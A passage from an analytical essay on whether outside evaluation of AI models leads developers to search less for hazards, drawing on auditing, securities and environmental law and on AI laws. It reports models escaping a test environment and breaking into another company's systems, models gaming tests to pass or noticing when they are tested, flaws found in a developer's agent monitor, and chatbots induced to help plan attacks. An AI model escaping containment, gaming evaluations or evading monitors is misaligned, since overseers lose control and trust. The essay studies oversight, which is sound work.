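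In company accounting, researchers could compare complete records of weaknesses, including repaired ones, at companies just above and just below the $75 million line. However, a company near the line can sometimes keep the value of its public shares below it to avoid the audit, so some companies would in effect have chosen their group. To reduce this problem, researchers could follow companies that lost the outside audit because of a rule change, such as the wider exemption the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in May 2019, and see whether their own staff began to find more weaknesses.

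Duflo and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirement, because they randomly chose which plants in Gujarat got better auditors. Bedard and Graham come closest to meeting the second, because they recorded who found what. If Duflo and colleagues had also collected the pollution readings each plant took for itself, they could have seen whether plants with honest auditors measured more or less often than the others.

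## What the record of AI developers shows

Unlike the Gujarat plants, AI developers publish accounts of many of the safety tests they run themselves. A company usually releases a new model with a system card, a report that gives test results and often lists the tests that outsiders carried out. If outside evaluation makes developers search less, a long series of these reports might show it. So far, the reports contain a good deal of information about who tests AI models, but much less about how one party's testing affects the other's.

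### Who tests the models

Developers still run most published evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models, the most capable ones, to the organisations that ran them. Of these, 68% were internal, an average of nearly five per card, compared with a little over two external ones. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from companies they help to evaluate.

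*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluators under contract to the developer from fully independent ones, but many organisations fall between the two. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

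Government institutes also test models, notably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their work depends partly on the developer's. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks companies for the results of their internal tests so that the institute can calibrate its own.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. A board committee receives reports from the internal team and the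 external assessor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing.

The inside team and the outside evaluator will therefore look for the same weaknesses. In the Berlin inspection experiments, people in that position checked less when only the pair's joint result counted, but not when each person expected feedback on their own work. The board committee could give them that feedback by comparing the two reports.

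Some evaluators now work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

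In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three will examine OpenAI's own checks as well as its models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that METR will look for dangerous behaviour that in-house tests may have missed and test whether OpenAI's systems can recognise it. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developer and whether existing safeguards would notice. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. The fourth, Goodfire, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that those researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work.

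### What evaluators ask for and what they get

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets five conditions.

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators have the last word on what they write.
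2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets.
4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding would survive them.
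5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

None of these conditions requires the developer to keep looking for hazards itself. The fifth assumes it will, because giving evaluators the same access as the in-house risk team is worth less if the company has cut that team. The second could help, since a published disagreement between evaluators and staff may reveal what the staff missed.

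Current arrangements fall well short of the letter. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access will not be "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

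Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company under investigation controls much of the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations good choices but finds that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

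Outside evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to a standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the break-in, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

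A developer that knows how rushed these tests are has little reason to rely on them. In the toy maker's model, if the laboratory finds 10% of hazards, the careful firm reduces its own search only enough to find 72% of hazards instead of 80%. The share of hazards that go unfound then rises from 20% to about 25%, so a hurried evaluation could still do slight harm. It would do more harm if managers judged the evaluation by the evaluator's reputation and forgot that it had lasted four days.

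### What companies do with outside findings

The largest study of how AI companies react to outside evaluation is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh and colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

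Many of those findings gave a company nothing to fix, but Casper and colleagues classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own published safety frameworks treat as credible. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly link it to the outside finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

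Casper and colleagues found some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

The share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, because a quiet repair counts as no response. A company might keep a repair quiet because describing the fix could help attackers, or because admitting the problem could help someone suing the company. It may also have already found the problem itself and see no reason to credit an outsider. Public documents don't show how many of the 154 findings led to quiet repairs.

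The figure is even weaker evidence of how hard the companies search. Suppose one developer finds 90 hazards itself, and outsiders find another 10, which it repairs without comment. A second developer does no testing, and outsiders find 50 hazards, 40 of which it repairs with public thanks. The first developer would score 0% on this measure and the second 80%.

The study is more useful as evidence of how much a company loses when outside evaluators find a hazard. If a company can leave a serious finding unanswered and governments almost never act on it, the company may lose little beyond bad publicity. In the toy maker's model, a careful firm reduces its own search when it would lose much less from being caught than from a missed hazard. This is only weak evidence, since quiet repairs cost money and bad publicity can drive away customers.

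### When an outside finding improves the developer's work

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside review. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that evaluate themselves, given what happened in other industries, and that rigorous audits would improve safety. They also cite problems that AISI and CAISI found and developers fixed before release.

Those examples show that outsiders can find hazards and that developers fix some of them, but not that the developers searched harder themselves. A company could fix everything the institutes report while running fewer tests of its own than before.

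METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because it found weaknesses in a tool that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents. Fixing that tool would let Anthropic find more hazards with the same staff and effort.

A clearer case of added testing followed a report by GAO. In spring 2026, its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to supply information that could help someone plan an attack, spending less than 12 hours testing each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI then gave the requests behind 325 of the responses to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

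OpenAI could hardly have run that test without GAO's work, so an outside finding did lead to more in-house testing. But because the test repeated GAO's questions, it could show whether a known gap had narrowed and was unlikely to reveal a hazard that GAO had missed. OpenAI was also disputing parts of GAO's report at the time, and a favourable result would clearly have helped its case.

Developers describe outside evaluation as an addition to their own work. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm internal results and supplement the company's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence. These statements are weak evidence that developers keep up their own testing, because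 a company that meant to cut its tests would be unlikely to announce it.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a company can release a model unless an evaluator shows that it is dangerous, the company does not have to show that the model is safe and may benefit from knowing less about it.

Whether outside evaluation weakens a developer's own search depends largely on what happens when the evaluator finds nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has a strong reason to search if an uninformed boss approves nothing without evidence. That reason disappears for a developer whose model passes whenever the evaluator finds no hazard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company's practices as well as its models, so a company with no tests of its own to show would presumably do badly.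 The objection is therefore stronger against short tests of a finished model than against the audits they propose.

### Hazards that developers are better placed to find

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, weigh the developer's conflict of interest against the information and skill that a good evaluation needs. The developer usually has more of the information, because it can study a model for months during training, knows what went into the training data, and can test the model before adding safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outsiders mostly tested models with safeguards already in place, so they could not see what the models would do if the safeguards failed. This has begun to change, and Charnock and colleagues cite outside tests in 2026 of models without the usual safeguards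 and of models that companies use only internally.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts in a risk analysis. The developer would report the rest, and the outsiders would mainly judge what the evidence means. On that view, the developer's own search matters more as outside review spreads, because reviewers rely mostly on what the developer reports.

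Besides being numerous and independent, outsiders have a wider range of expertise than developers and can respond quickly to new problems, according to *FLARE-AI*. For example, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, while a developer may employ a few biologists.

It can make sense for a developer to leave some hazards to outside evaluators even if its own team is better at finding every kind. Suppose the developer's team can find six training faults a week, or three ways to get dangerous biological information out of a model. An outside team can find one training fault a week, or two of the biological problems. If each team spends one week on each task, together they find seven training faults and five biological problems. If the outside team instead spends both weeks on biology, and the developer spends a third of a week on biology and the rest on training faults, they find ten training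 faults and still find five biological problems.

In this example, the developer's own biology testing has fallen by two thirds, and the model is safer as a result. So a developer that drops a test after outsiders take it over may be dividing the labour sensibly. Dropping the test does harm if the developer spends the freed time on something other than safety, or if the outsiders later leave and nobody resumes the test.

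For some hazards, neither in-house nor outside testers have much of an advantage. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the usual tests. Evaluators told NPR that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may change their behaviour to pass. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool both groups of testers.

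### Looking for signs of substitution

If outside tests were displacing in-house ones, some system cards might cite only outside evaluators for a particular risk, or a developer might drop its own test soon after an outside one began. If outside tests encouraged developers to search for hazards, new in-house tests should follow outside findings.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that about two thirds of the tests across 75 cards are still developers' own, which makes it unlikely that outside evaluation has entirely replaced internal testing. But that total could hide individual risks that developers have left to others. The number of tests is also a crude measure of effort, because one test may take an afternoon and another several months.

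*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern that looks most like outside evaluation replacing developers' own. The researchers compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models against 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

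For bias, the decline in developers' reporting is what one would expect if they were leaving the work to outsiders. But reporting on environmental impact also declined, which makes that explanation less convincing, because Reuel and colleagues did not find that outsiders did better in that area, and only developers can speak with authority about their own infrastructure. Something other than outside testing probably caused at least part of the decline. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

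The study also measured what developers reported, which may differ from what they tested. It covered social impacts such as bias and privacy but left out the dangerous-capability tests that METR, Apollo and AISI run, and developers may treat the risk of a biological weapon differently from the risk of a biased answer.

By contrast, OpenAI's replay of GAO's requests is a clear case of an in-house test that followed an outside one. Google's report that outside testers help it find gaps in its methods is weaker evidence of the same kind. None of these sources documents a developer dropping a test because an outsider had taken it over. Finding out how often that happens would require tracking each developer's tests for each risk from one system card to the next.

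Even then, other changes could produce the same patterns. A developer may retire a test because every new model gets full marks on it. It may also invite outsiders to test the risks that worry it most, in which case internal and outside testing would increase together without either causing the other. Serious incidents have a similar effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reason both to tighten its own checks and to let outsiders in. California has since sued the company over what the state counts as 80 incidents of lost control. Developers also choose what goes into a system card, so a company may keep running a test after dropping it from the card.

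### Data that would isolate the effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of outside evaluation on an AI developer's own search for hazards. The most useful data for such a study would be dated lists of the hazards each party found, made before either saw the other's results.

If METR found 20 hazards in a model and OpenAI's staff had already recorded 12 of them, this would suggest that OpenAI's own search finds about 60% of hazards, assuming the two searches were independent. If METR found another 20 in a similar model a year later and OpenAI had recorded only eight, OpenAI's search would appear to have weakened. Both estimates would be too high if the two teams tend to find the same easy hazards, but the fall would still be evidence of weakening as long as that tendency stayed the same. METR's two assessments at OpenAI could provide some of the figures needed.

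Transluce's pilot could provide another measure, because it examines the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. If both assessments used the same criteria, they could show whether the in-house tests had improved or declined. A researcher could then compare how those tests had changed for risks that outsiders had been testing and for risks that they had not.

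Outside measurements of the finished models would also help. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, tracks 17 indicators across developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that one indicator is how often a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such figures show which hazards remain in a model, but not whether the developer missed them or found them and released the model anyway.

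The best data on this question may stay confidential. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that evaluators share anonymous summaries of recurring failures. These summaries would help other testers but conceal which developer had changed its own search. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee's members may be among the few people able to compare what OpenAI's own tests caught with what those tests missed.

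## Legal duties and rewards that keep the developer searching

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how hard to search for hazards. Lawmakers can order a developer to search, or they can change what it loses when it misses a hazard (D), when it lets the evaluator find one first (F) and when it finds one itself (G). Other industries have had such rules for decades, and the rules have failed in some instructive ways.

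### Managers who may not lean on the auditor

One remedy for free riding is to forbid it, as the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2003) told managers that they cannot delegate their yearly assessment to the auditor, or just accept responsibility for tests the auditor ran. Managers must keep their own evidence, and just asking staff whether the controls work is usually not enough.

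The auditor helps enforce this. The US audit regulator's standard for these audits, PCAOB *AS 2201*, requires managers to state in writing that they did not base their assessment on the auditor's work. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

The ban on reliance sets a minimum amount of search and does not change D, F or G, but other parts of the rules change F and G. An auditor who finds a serious error in the accounts that the company's controls would have missed must treat it as a sign of a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that could let a large error through. This raises F. Managers who find a material weakness themselves must disclose it and may not call the controls effective. This raises G, which on its own would discourage them from looking.

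Timing reduces that second effect. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) lets managers call the controls effective if they have fixed every material weakness by the end of the financial year, although they may still have to disclose those weaknesses. A company that finds a weakness in March has nine months to fix it, while one that waits for the auditor to find it may have a few weeks or no time at all.

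The standard also doesn't require auditors to look for weaknesses less serious than a material one, and it bars them from issuing a report that says they noticed none. Even after a clean audit, a sensible manager should therefore assume that nobody else is searching for these lesser weaknesses.

The ban could fail if managers do only a superficial check of their own. In the toy maker's model, a rule that made the careful firm find 80% of hazards would cut the share missed by both the firm and a laboratory that finds 30% of them from 31% to 14%. But a regulator can't observe what share of hazards a firm finds. It can check records and signatures, and the SEC's guidance deliberately gives managers a lot of freedom, including to use self-assessment where they judge the risk to be low. A signed statement is good evidence that managers didn't copy the auditor's work, but it doesn't show much about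 how thoroughly they searched.

### Bankers who may

Securities law takes the opposite approach with underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares and bonds to the public. The company files a registration statement describing its business and accounts. If the statement is misleading, the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets buyers sue the company, its directors, its accountants and the underwriter. The underwriter can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. For parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, it doesn't have to investigate and need only show that it believed them and had no reasonable ground not to.

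This is a liability shield like the one in the argument about clean reports, and it lowers D for the underwriter. A federal court considered its limits in 2004, after the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud. According to *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, underwriters may rely on audited accounts, but the audit alone no longer protects them if there are red flags, meaning facts that cast doubt on the accounts. They cannot rely in this way on a comfort letter, in which an accountant gives limited assurance about unaudited interim figures.

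The opinion describes an earlier case in which underwriters found a memo showing that a software company had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts and checked the accounting method with other firms. An appeals court found this reasonable, but noted that the audit would not have protected the underwriters if they had found the memo and done nothing.

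The exception works best when an underwriter receives warnings without looking for them. An underwriter that searches and finds the memo must pay for an inquiry or lose its defence, while one that never opened the file can argue that it had no reason for doubt. So the red-flag rule restores D where the warning signs were obvious, but adds to G where they were hidden.

Time pressure makes a shallow search more tempting. Underwriters once had weeks to investigate a company. Since the early 1980s, large companies have been able to register securities in advance and then pick an underwriter within hours. Underwriters worried that companies would favour whoever asked the fewest questions, but the SEC declined to lower the standard for their investigations and advised them to study likely clients ahead of time.

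The company that issues the securities gets none of this protection and is liable for a false statement however carefully it or its auditor checked. This seems to me the most useful feature for other industries, because the parties around the developer can rely on the evaluator without reducing the developer's own D. A hospital, for example, might be allowed to rely on an independent evaluation of an AI model, while the model's developer would still be liable for any hazard the evaluator missed.

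### A duty to find out

American courts have long judged manufacturers by what an expert in their field would have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about an insulation worker who fell ill from asbestos, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products, in proportion to the danger. A firm therefore can't escape liability by pleading ignorance of something an expert would have found out. This rule keeps D high for firms that don't look. The rule fails where nobody has done the research an expert would read, and where victims can't trace their illness to the product, which is Wagner's complaint about slow-acting poisons.

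Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it, with data on its properties and hazards, before selling it. Officials summarise this rule as "no data, no market". Larger quantities require more data. A company that hasn't gathered the data can't sell the substance, whether or not it is dangerous, much as under the ban without proof in Figueroa and colleagues' model.

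REACH requires testing before anyone is harmed, but it relies on a list of required tests. A company can complete the list and look no further, and a substance sold in small quantities needs little data even if it is very toxic. Someone also has to check the quality of the data. Companies registering the same substance must share the results of animal tests and split the costs, which spares animals and stops one company from free riding on another's spending. But sharing may leave only one set of results, with no other set to reveal a mistake.

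### Why a fine for every known hazard discourages looking

Suppose a regulator fines the toy maker $150,000 for each hazard found before sale, no matter who finds it. This discourages the firm from looking, because if it doesn't look, the 30% laboratory will probably miss the hazard and the firm may never pay. F and G both rise by $150,000, while D stays at $300,000, assuming this figure already includes any fine after a recall.

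| Rule | F | G | Hazards the firm finds | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $0 | $0 | 56% | 31% |
| $150,000 for every known hazard | $150,000 | $150,000 | 28% | 50% |
| 75% off if the firm finds and reports it | $150,000 | $37,500 | 58% | 29% |
| No fine if the firm finds and reports it | $150,000 | $0 | 68% | 22% |

The flat fine halves the firm's search. A 75% discount repairs the damage, but leaves the firm searching only slightly harder than it would with no fines at all. In this model, a discounted fine beats no fine only if the discount is larger than the evaluator's chance of missing the hazard, which here is 70%. With a laboratory that finds 75% of hazards, any discount above 25% would do. (The comparison ignores the possibility that fines lead firms to design safer toys in the first place.)

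A firm's own search can also help the regulator catch it. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors reviewed its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

Their model shows why ordinary fines can't easily solve this. In an invented example, a leak does $100,000 of harm and is equally likely to cost $40,000 or $150,000 to repair. The firm can learn the repair cost and fix the leak only if it investigates. The regulator detects the leak half the time if the firm has investigated and left records, and a fifth of the time if it hasn't. With a fine of $200,000, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $100,000 for an unrepaired leak, so it makes the repair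 only when that costs $40,000, which is also the best choice for society. Its average cost is $70,000, while a firm that never investigates expects to pay only $40,000. Before counting the cost of the investigation itself, investigating saves society $30,000 on average but leaves the firm $30,000 worse off.

Raising the fine to $500,000 for every firm doesn't help much. The firm now gains $5,000 by investigating, but it would also spend $150,000 to repair a leak that does $100,000 of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose raising the fine only for firms that did not investigate. If those firms pay $500,000 and the others still pay $200,000, not investigating costs a firm $100,000 on average. The firm then gains $30,000 by investigating, which is exactly what society gains.

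But a regulator often can't tell which firms have investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three clues: how the regulator came to detect the violation, whether the firm disclosed it and whether the firm took steps to correct it. In 1996, the legal scholar Dana worried that immunity for firms that audit themselves would weaken their reasons to prevent violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that higher fines for firms that don't investigate can encourage investigation without making violations cheaper.

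### Discounts for firms that come forward

Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can save money by letting violators report themselves and pay slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. Violations remain about as unattractive as before, and the regulator has to investigate only those who don't report. But this part of the economic case for rewarding self-reporting has little to do with search because, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, violators in the model already know what they have done. A firm that doesn't know whether it has committed a violation expects to pay about the same whether or not it finds out, so it gains almost nothing by searching unless the search also shows it how to prevent harm cheaply.

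Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, ask how to make companies police their own employees. If a company pays for every offence that comes to light, its own investigations can increase what it pays. If it pays only when it failed to investigate, a diligent company pays nothing for the harm its employees still cause, and may expand a harmful business too far. They recommend a high penalty, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. For an offence that does $100,000 of harm and that the authorities detect a quarter of the time, the diligent company would pay $400,000 and a negligent one would pay more.

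Unlike a full shield from liability, a discounted penalty leaves the company with a reason to prevent harm after it has earned the discount. The extra penalty for negligence also makes the company's warnings to its staff believable. Without it, employees might expect the company not to investigate offences, because investigations are expensive.

The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which revised the agency's Audit Policy, is the best-known discount in practice, and it lowers G. A firm that finds a violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine, and one that finds it some other way can avoid 75% of that part. The firm must report the violation within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It gets no discount if a similar violation occurred at the same site in the previous three years.

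The policy also requires the firm to find the violation before the government or someone else probably would have. That keeps F well above G and gives firms a reason to search before the inspector arrives. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said they did so partly to find and correct violations before inspectors found them. More than half of respondents said they would expand their audits in return for lower penalties. This is unusually direct evidence that outside inspection can encourage search, though the companies were describing their own motives and had an interest in lower penalties.

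Another condition excludes violations that a legally required test reveals, since the EPA has no need to reward firms for tests they must run anyway. But when a regulator makes a voluntary test compulsory, the firm loses its discount on any violations the test finds, which gives it a reason to do the test badly if that is easy to do.

The discount is also unavailable for violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent danger, so G could stay high for the worst hazards. Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused relief on these grounds fewer than a dozen times, according to figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. The agency may be lenient, or firms with serious violations may rarely come forward. The second explanation would fit the early reports, which mostly disclosed minor violations.

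Some American states went further and made companies' environmental audits confidential, so that neither regulators nor victims could use them in court. By 2000, 21 states had such a privilege. The privilege lowers G, but it can also lower D by depriving victims of evidence. The EPA opposes these laws, though it has promised not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

A discount on a fine is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to pay the full fine. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) describes a December 2025 memo in which the EPA's enforcement office put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. The National Law Review reports that some people in industry think the change could benefit companies with weaker compliance programmes and remove the incentive to invest in such programmes. In the toy maker's model, the change they describe would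 be a fall in F.

Firms also need to be able to predict the reward. A firm with only an even chance of having a $150,000 fine waived should count G as $75,000 when it decides whether to search. In 2025, the Criminal Division of the US Justice Department made its reward more certain. Companies that voluntarily disclose an offence and have no aggravating factors are now guaranteed not to be prosecuted, where before there was only a presumption against prosecution, according to Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*.

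### Insurance with some of the loss left over

Insurance pays for harm that a firm would otherwise pay for, so its immediate effect is to lower D. Insurers call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. They can limit it by leaving part of the loss with the firm, through a deductible or a copayment, and by monitoring the firm and adjusting its premium accordingly.

Suppose a missed hazard would do $300,000 of damage, but the firm has only $100,000 to lose. The firm is otherwise like the careful toy maker, and it works alongside the 30% laboratory.

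| Insurance | D, as the firm sees it | Hazards the firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 19% |
| Full cover at a fixed price | $0 | 0% |
| Fixed price, with a $100,000 deductible | $100,000 | 19% |
| Full cover, at a price that reflects the firm's search | $300,000 | 56% |

The deductible only restores the search that the firm would do without insurance. Insurance leads the firm to search more than that when the insurer can judge its testing and set premiums accordingly, because the firm then pays through those premiums for harm that it could not have paid for afterwards.

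Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases of insurers succeeding and failing at this. Some insurers have audited their customers' risk management and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that mainly harm people other than a firm's customers, because market pressure is weak in those cases and people are bad at thinking about rare disasters.

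For frontier AI, Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks. The best insurer would be a specialist covering the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by them. A developer could not insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

If an insurer lowers the premium for any model with a clean outside evaluation, a developer can still earn the discount without searching for hazards itself. To prevent this, the premium would also have to depend on the developer's own tests, and the insurer would need staff who can tell good tests from bad ones. Judging the tests may be hard with so few past disasters to learn from.

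### Protecting employees who report hazards

A company that conceals a hazard has to trust everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. Laws that protect whistle-blowers make concealment riskier, which encourages companies to repair and disclose the hazards they find, but not necessarily to search for them. As in Lee's model of secret tests, a firm that fears a leak may choose not to run the test. Protection raises G for firms that would have concealed the result but changes it little for firms that would have repaired the hazard anyway.

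Whistleblower protection does more to keep a developer searching for hazards if it also covers employees who report that the company isn't looking. If the company cancels a test, there are no results to leak, but a tester can still report the cancellation. This works best where the company had a duty to run the test, because the employee can then point to a clear violation.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended both whistle-blower protection and a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators of AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the most capable models and includes whistle-blower protection. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the law. Since the law requires large developers to follow the safety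 plans they publish, it should protect these employees if they report that the company skipped a promised test.

### What the AI laws require

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses its most capable models for catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. The law doesn't specify how much of the testing outsiders or the developer must do, so a company could in principle write a framework that uses no outsiders or one that leaves most of the testing to them.

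Mandatory disclosure can discourage firms from learning about their products, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. SB 53 eases this problem by making the developer commit to a framework before it knows the results. But the developer chooses what to promise, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits. The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed that December, left the audits out and largely follows SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

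The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and to attack them to find weaknesses. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to running their own evaluations.

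The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, the company must still do its own evaluation of the model.

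| Rule | Developer's own evaluation | Outside evaluation | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required | Required of companies that sign the Code, with two exemptions | No, though the company's own may stand alone under an exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment required, in a form the developer chooses | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Largely up to the developer |
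| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Optional | Largely up to the developer |
| Accord of September 2026 | Promised | Promised | No, but the accord is voluntary |

The European approach comes closest to the ban on reliance in Sarbanes-Oxley, but it doesn't require managers to sign a statement that they did not base their assessment on the outsider's work. A developer could run a light set of tests, wait for the independent evaluators and concentrate on whatever they find. None of the three laws penalizes a developer less for a hazard it finds itself than for one it leaves to an outsider, so they do little to widen the gap between F and G.

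## Designing the outside evaluation to reward the developer's own search

The design of an outside evaluation affects where the developer looks for hazards and how hard it looks, even if the law stays the same. The designer decides what to test, how much to announce beforehand, and whether to examine the product or the developer's search.

### Searching where the test will be

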